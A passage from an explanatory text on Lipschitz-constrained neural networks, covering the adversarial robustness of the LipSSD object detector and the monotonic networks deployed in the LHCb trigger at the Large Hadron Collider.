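| LARD, 1 | LipSSD, scaled | 95.4 | 17.2 | 24.4 |
| LARD, 1 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 47.7 |

On Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes of everyday objects, LipSSD lost 22 points on unattacked images. On KITTI (three classes of road users) and LARD (airport runways), it lost at most 3. The constraint seems to reduce clean performance only slightly when there are few classes. As in classification, a temperature in the loss adjusts the balance between clean performance and robustness.

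Lébé and colleagues also combined the scaled version with adversarial training on Pascal VOC. At an attack size of 5, it scored 53.7 against an attack that changes the labels, while an ordinary SSD trained the same way scored 38.4. Against the two kinds of attack used in training, it scored slightly lower than the ordinary SSD. Training a LipSSD took about twice as long, but the finished detector needs no extra computation.

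### Monotonic networks at the Large Hadron Collider

Some applications need a score that never falls when a particular input rises. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* gets this guarantee from a Lipschitz bound. Let g be a network whose slope in each input direction lies between −λ and λ, and let S be the set of inputs that must never lower the score. The network computes

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the inputs in S).

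The added term has slope λ in each of these inputs, so the slope of f lies between 0 and 2λ.

The method bounds each slope separately, so it measures changes to the input in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute changes. An ℓ2 limit of λ would rule out functions the network may need. For example, to make f flat in two inputs, g needs a slope of −λ in both, and that gradient has ℓ2 length √2 · λ. The method uses GroupSort because a flat f requires g to reach its maximum slope, which norm-constrained ReLU networks often can't do.

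The developers designed the method for LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. Protons collide there up to 40 million times a second, and the experiment can store only a small fraction of the data, so a trigger system decides in real time which collisions to keep. One task is to find particles containing a beauty or charm quark, which typically travel about a centimetre before they decay. Physicists want unusually long distances and high momenta to raise the network's score, even beyond the range of the training data, because such events might reveal new physics. The Lipschitz bound also limits how much the score can change when the detector's behaviour drifts slightly.

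LHCb has put these networks into operation. According to *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, the experiment was already using the algorithm to collect data in 2022. *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3* (Schulte, Delaney and colleagues, 2023) still described the implementation as in progress, but later that year *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* reported that the networks were deployed in the last stage of the trigger. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) describes two networks that make the final selection, one for decays with two charged particles and one for decays with three. It reports that they perform better than the decision trees from LHCb's previous run and meet the new system's stricter speed requirements.
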